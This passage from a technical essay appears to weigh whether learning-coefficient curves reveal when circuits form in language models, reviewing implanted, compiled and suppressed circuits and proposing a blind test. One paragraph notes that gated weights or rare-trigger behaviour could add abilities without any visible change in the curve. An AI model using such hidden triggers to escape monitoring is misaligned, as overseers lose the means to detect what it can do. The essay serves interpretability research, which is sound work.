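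Two of their findings suggest difficulties for an LLC test. Replacing the outputs of components outside the circuit with averages had no effect, but replacing them with zero did have an effect for some components. The strict penalty lets a component contribute a constant, and LLC sampling disturbs constants too. A component labelled as outside the circuit could therefore have a substantial refined LLC.

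The team also found that the models' gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until the answers were perfect. When a model chooses between two answers, the curvature of its loss with respect to the difference in their scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one answer. This is 0.09 when p is 0.9, but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999. The estimator could therefore measure almost no curvature for a circuit that works almost perfectly.

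### Writing algorithms into language models

InterpBench models are much smaller than Pythia-1B, and each does only one task. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) moved closer to a realistic setting by training GPT-2-large, a pretrained model with 774 million parameters, to imitate the internal activity of compiled programs. They also penalised changes to the model's predictions on ordinary text. Accuracy reached 99.9% on recognising balanced brackets, 95.0% on addition and 99.2% on counting.

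Only the bracket model generalised well. It was 98.5% accurate on strings three times as long as those in training, compared with 88.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. The addition model solved 0.9% of four-digit sums, and the counting model got 2.8% right on inputs three times the training length. A model can therefore represent a program's variables on familiar inputs without having learned the whole program.

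In November 2026, two studies avoided this problem by writing weights directly, without training on the task. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) compiled arithmetic into two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, by widening their internal activations and adding between 1 and 2.4 million nonzero weights. On six-digit problems, accuracy was 99.17% in one model and 100% in the other.

In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI agent write extra attention heads and MLP neurons into models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. The agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 6 digits, but the resulting circuits multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits with 100% accuracy on the test problems. One of these circuits has 100 heads and 6,252 neurons.

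The new parts sit behind gates that open only for the intended kind of problem. On more than a million tokens of Wikipedia text, the altered models' predictions were identical to the originals'. If every gate stays shut with some margin, small changes to the new weights don't affect the loss on such text either, so the weights add nothing to the true LLC. An LLC curve based on ordinary text could therefore stay flat while a model gained a new ability. This is another argument against claim 4, that a flat curve means nothing formed, although nobody has measured this. A learned behaviour that depends on a rare trigger could be just as hard to detect.

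A circuit that operates on ordinary text would make a fairer test. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) wrote an induction circuit by hand into a 127-million-parameter model whose other weights were random, then trained the model on English text. They matched the scale of the circuit's weights to that of the random ones, so the model differed from an ordinary starting point in structure but not in the overall scale of its weights. After 30 million words, its median loss was about 0.23 lower than that of models without the circuit.

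The written circuit also determined where the trained model's induction heads formed. Without it, the heads formed in entirely different places in three runs from the same starting weights. Knowing the location in advance would let researchers measure refined LLCs for the same heads in every run. But Fittschen and colleagues added the circuit only at the start of training, and a test of LLC curves also needs circuits that appear later in training.

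### Holding a circuit back

Researchers can also keep a circuit from forming and see what is missing from the learning-coefficient curve. The most useful models for this come from *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025). The team trained two 1-billion-parameter models with Pythia's settings and data. In one, they ignored the loss on every token that an induction circuit could predict, which was 31.7% of all tokens. The text still contained the repetitions, but training did not directly reward the model for copying them.

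At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, and the altered model 13.3%. A control trained with the same number of random tokens ignored scored 93.5%, so less training signal alone doesn't explain the difference. The altered model still learned tasks such as naming a country's capital from a few examples, at about the same time as the ordinary one, so comparing the two models isolates induction fairly well.

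The team released checkpoints saved every 100 steps. Between steps 950 and 3,800, when most of the known Pythia circuits appear, there are 29 of them, compared with Pythia's three. If induction bends the LLC curve, the bend should be clear in the ordinary model and the random control but weak or absent in the altered model. The altered model is far from a minimum of the ordinary loss, so researchers would need to measure changes relative to each checkpoint's own predictions, as Ji and colleagues did. Most of the results come from one seed per condition.

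Wang and Murfet (2026) controlled the formation of induction heads in the 3-million-parameter language model with five stages. Their paper, *Patterning*, introduced the method behind *Patterning in Practice*. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely linked to the induction circuit, then multiplied those tokens' normal training weight by zero, one, two or four. With four seeds for each setting, a weight of zero almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while higher weights made them form sooner. Researchers could use these settings to change when the circuit forms and check whether a bend in the LLC curve moves with it.

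### Choosing a solution by its LLC

Wang and Murfet's other experiment is the closest anyone has come to an intervention based on the LLC itself. They trained small transformers to decide whether brackets were properly nested. The training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order, such as ))((, so a model could get every training example right by checking the nesting or by counting each type of bracket. Its answers on the omitted strings showed which rule it had learned.

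The free energy formula implies that if two solutions have the same loss, the Bayesian odds favour the one with the lower LLC by a factor of n^Δλ, ignoring smaller terms, where n is the number of training examples and Δλ is the difference between the LLCs. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 1 would multiply the odds by 10,000. Wang and Murfet estimated how each kind of training string affected each solution's LLC, then built two new datasets to favour one solution or the other and trained 100 models on each dataset.

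| Training set | Change in LLC estimates | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Rise for nesting, little change for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Fall for both, much more for nesting | 0.497 |

Accuracy near 1 means a model checks nesting, and accuracy near 0 means it counts. Both datasets shifted the models in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet had meant the second to work by raising the LLC of the counting solution, but it worked for a different reason. They suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for their linear approximation.

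This experiment is better evidence than a correlation because it tested a prediction about training by changing the data. But the choice of strings may explain the result more simply. "Almost nested" strings are valid except for two extra closing brackets at the end, so counting is an easy way to reject them. "Almost equal" strings often have more closing than opening brackets partway through, which draws attention to the nesting rule. Someone who had never heard of the LLC might have chosen the same examples. Comparing them with strings chosen by intuition alone would show how much the LLC adds.

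The experiment also compares finished solutions and doesn't involve an LLC curve. It supports the idea that differences in LLC can help predict which algorithm a small network will learn, but it doesn't show that a bend in such a curve would reveal when the algorithm formed.

### A proposal for a blind test

In a proposed experiment, researchers would train models of several sizes, such as 3 million, 127 million and 1 billion parameters, on ordinary text. In half of the runs, they would use strict interchange intervention training to implant a circuit, starting at a random step and gradually increasing its strength. Recognising balanced brackets of several types is a good candidate task, because GPT-2-large scored 0% on it before Vergara-Browne and Soto's training. Induction would be a poor choice, because models soon develop induction heads without the implant.

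The other runs would serve as matched controls. The same components would get the same number of extra updates on the same inputs, also starting at a random step, but with a randomly chosen answer each time, so there would be no algorithm to learn. At every checkpoint in both groups, the researchers would use swaps to check whether the circuit was present, then seal the dates.

A separate analyst would receive only the LLC curves, in random order. Before seeing them, the analyst would fix the sampler settings and a rule for raising an alarm, using practice runs that don't count towards the result. An alarm while the circuit was forming would count as a hit, and any alarm in a control run would count as a false alarm. The analyst would also apply similar rules to the size of the weights, the size of the gradient and the Fisher trace. If those measures, which take less compute, did equally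 well, there would be little reason to use the LLC.

Sixty runs of each kind at each size would be a reasonable start, since 60 control runs without an alarm are just enough to put the false-alarm rate below 5%. To measure timing, experimenters could require the analyst to name one date for every implanted run and count it as correct if it fell within a window covering 5% of training. Random guessing would get about three of the 60 dates right on average, and would have only about a 1% chance of getting eight or more right.

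The compute required is manageable. Fittschen and colleagues trained a 127-million-parameter model on 100 million words in about 40 minutes on one chip, so 120 runs would take about 80 hours. At a billion parameters, researchers could start every run from the same public Pythia-1B checkpoint and continue training for 1,000 steps. By the usual estimate of training compute, 120 such runs would take about 45 days on one H200, and 20 LLC estimates per run would take another 50 days. But these runs would share most of their training history, so they would provide weaker evidence about other models than runs trained from scratch.

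The experimenters would choose when to implant each circuit, so they could test the learning-coefficient curve in a model whose natural circuits nobody understands. This avoids the extrapolator's circle, at least for implanted circuits.

### Objections to implanted circuits

Compiled circuits may be degenerate in ways that learned ones are not, as the example with two zero weights shows. This is the main reason to train the circuit into the model, or at least to match the scale of the surrounding weights, as Fittschen and colleagues do. Some ordinary training after the implant would also help, if the experimenters confirm that the algorithm has survived.

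Using training to implant the circuit causes a different problem, because the extra loss pulls the model away from a minimum of the ordinary loss. Suppose the ordinary loss for one parameter is (w − 1)² and the extra loss is w². Training on their sum moves w to 0.5, where the ordinary loss has a slope of −1. At the Pythia settings, this parameter would contribute about −2.2 to the LLC estimate, compared with 0.08 at a minimum of the ordinary loss. A sudden drop in the curve might then mean only that the extra training had started.

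The control runs would reveal much of this distortion, since they get extra training too. Researchers could also switch off the extra loss and let the model settle before measuring, though the circuit might fade if keeping it doesn't lower the loss on ordinary text. Measuring changes from the checkpoint's own predictions removes the slope altogether, but the extra training may still have moved the model to a region with different curvature.

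A single small circuit may also be too small to detect in a whole-model estimate. Suppose the estimate is 300, repeated measurements have a standard deviation of about 3, and the circuit adds 1. Detecting that change between two checkpoints at three standard errors would take about 160 estimates at each. For Pythia-1B, that is more than three days of computing per checkpoint, and the difference would still include the effects of everything else the model learned between them.

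Refined LLCs partly solve this problem because they can be restricted to the few heads and MLPs that contain the circuit. In a real search, though, nobody would know which components those are. An analyst who monitored all 144 components of Pythia-1B, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, would almost certainly get at least one. To keep the overall chance near 5%, the analyst would have to lower each component's false-alarm rate to about 0.035%, which would make real changes harder to detect. The blind test should therefore separately score the whole-model curve, the full set of component curves and the curves for the components known to contain the circuit.

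The most serious objection is that success with implanted circuits may not carry over to learned ones. An implanted circuit has a clear boundary and is added at a known time, whereas learned circuits often share components with other circuits, form slowly and move between heads. Lindner and colleagues regard tests on compiled models as a "minimum bar", and tests on implanted circuits are also a minimum bar. If the curve did not reveal a trained-in circuit that was active on the measured text, it would be hard to trust it for circuits with less clear boundaries and timing. If it did, researchers would still need evidence from natural circuits.

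Researchers could get some of that evidence from the induction circuit with little extra work. Fittschen and colleagues also took an induction circuit that a model had learned from English text and copied it into an otherwise random 127-million-parameter model. After 30 million words of further training, the copied circuit gave 79% of the advantage of starting with all the trained model's layers, while the hand-written circuit gave 102%. Researchers could measure refined LLCs for the heads in each version. If the estimates differed greatly even though the circuits did the same job, results from hand-written circuits would be a poor guide to learned ones.
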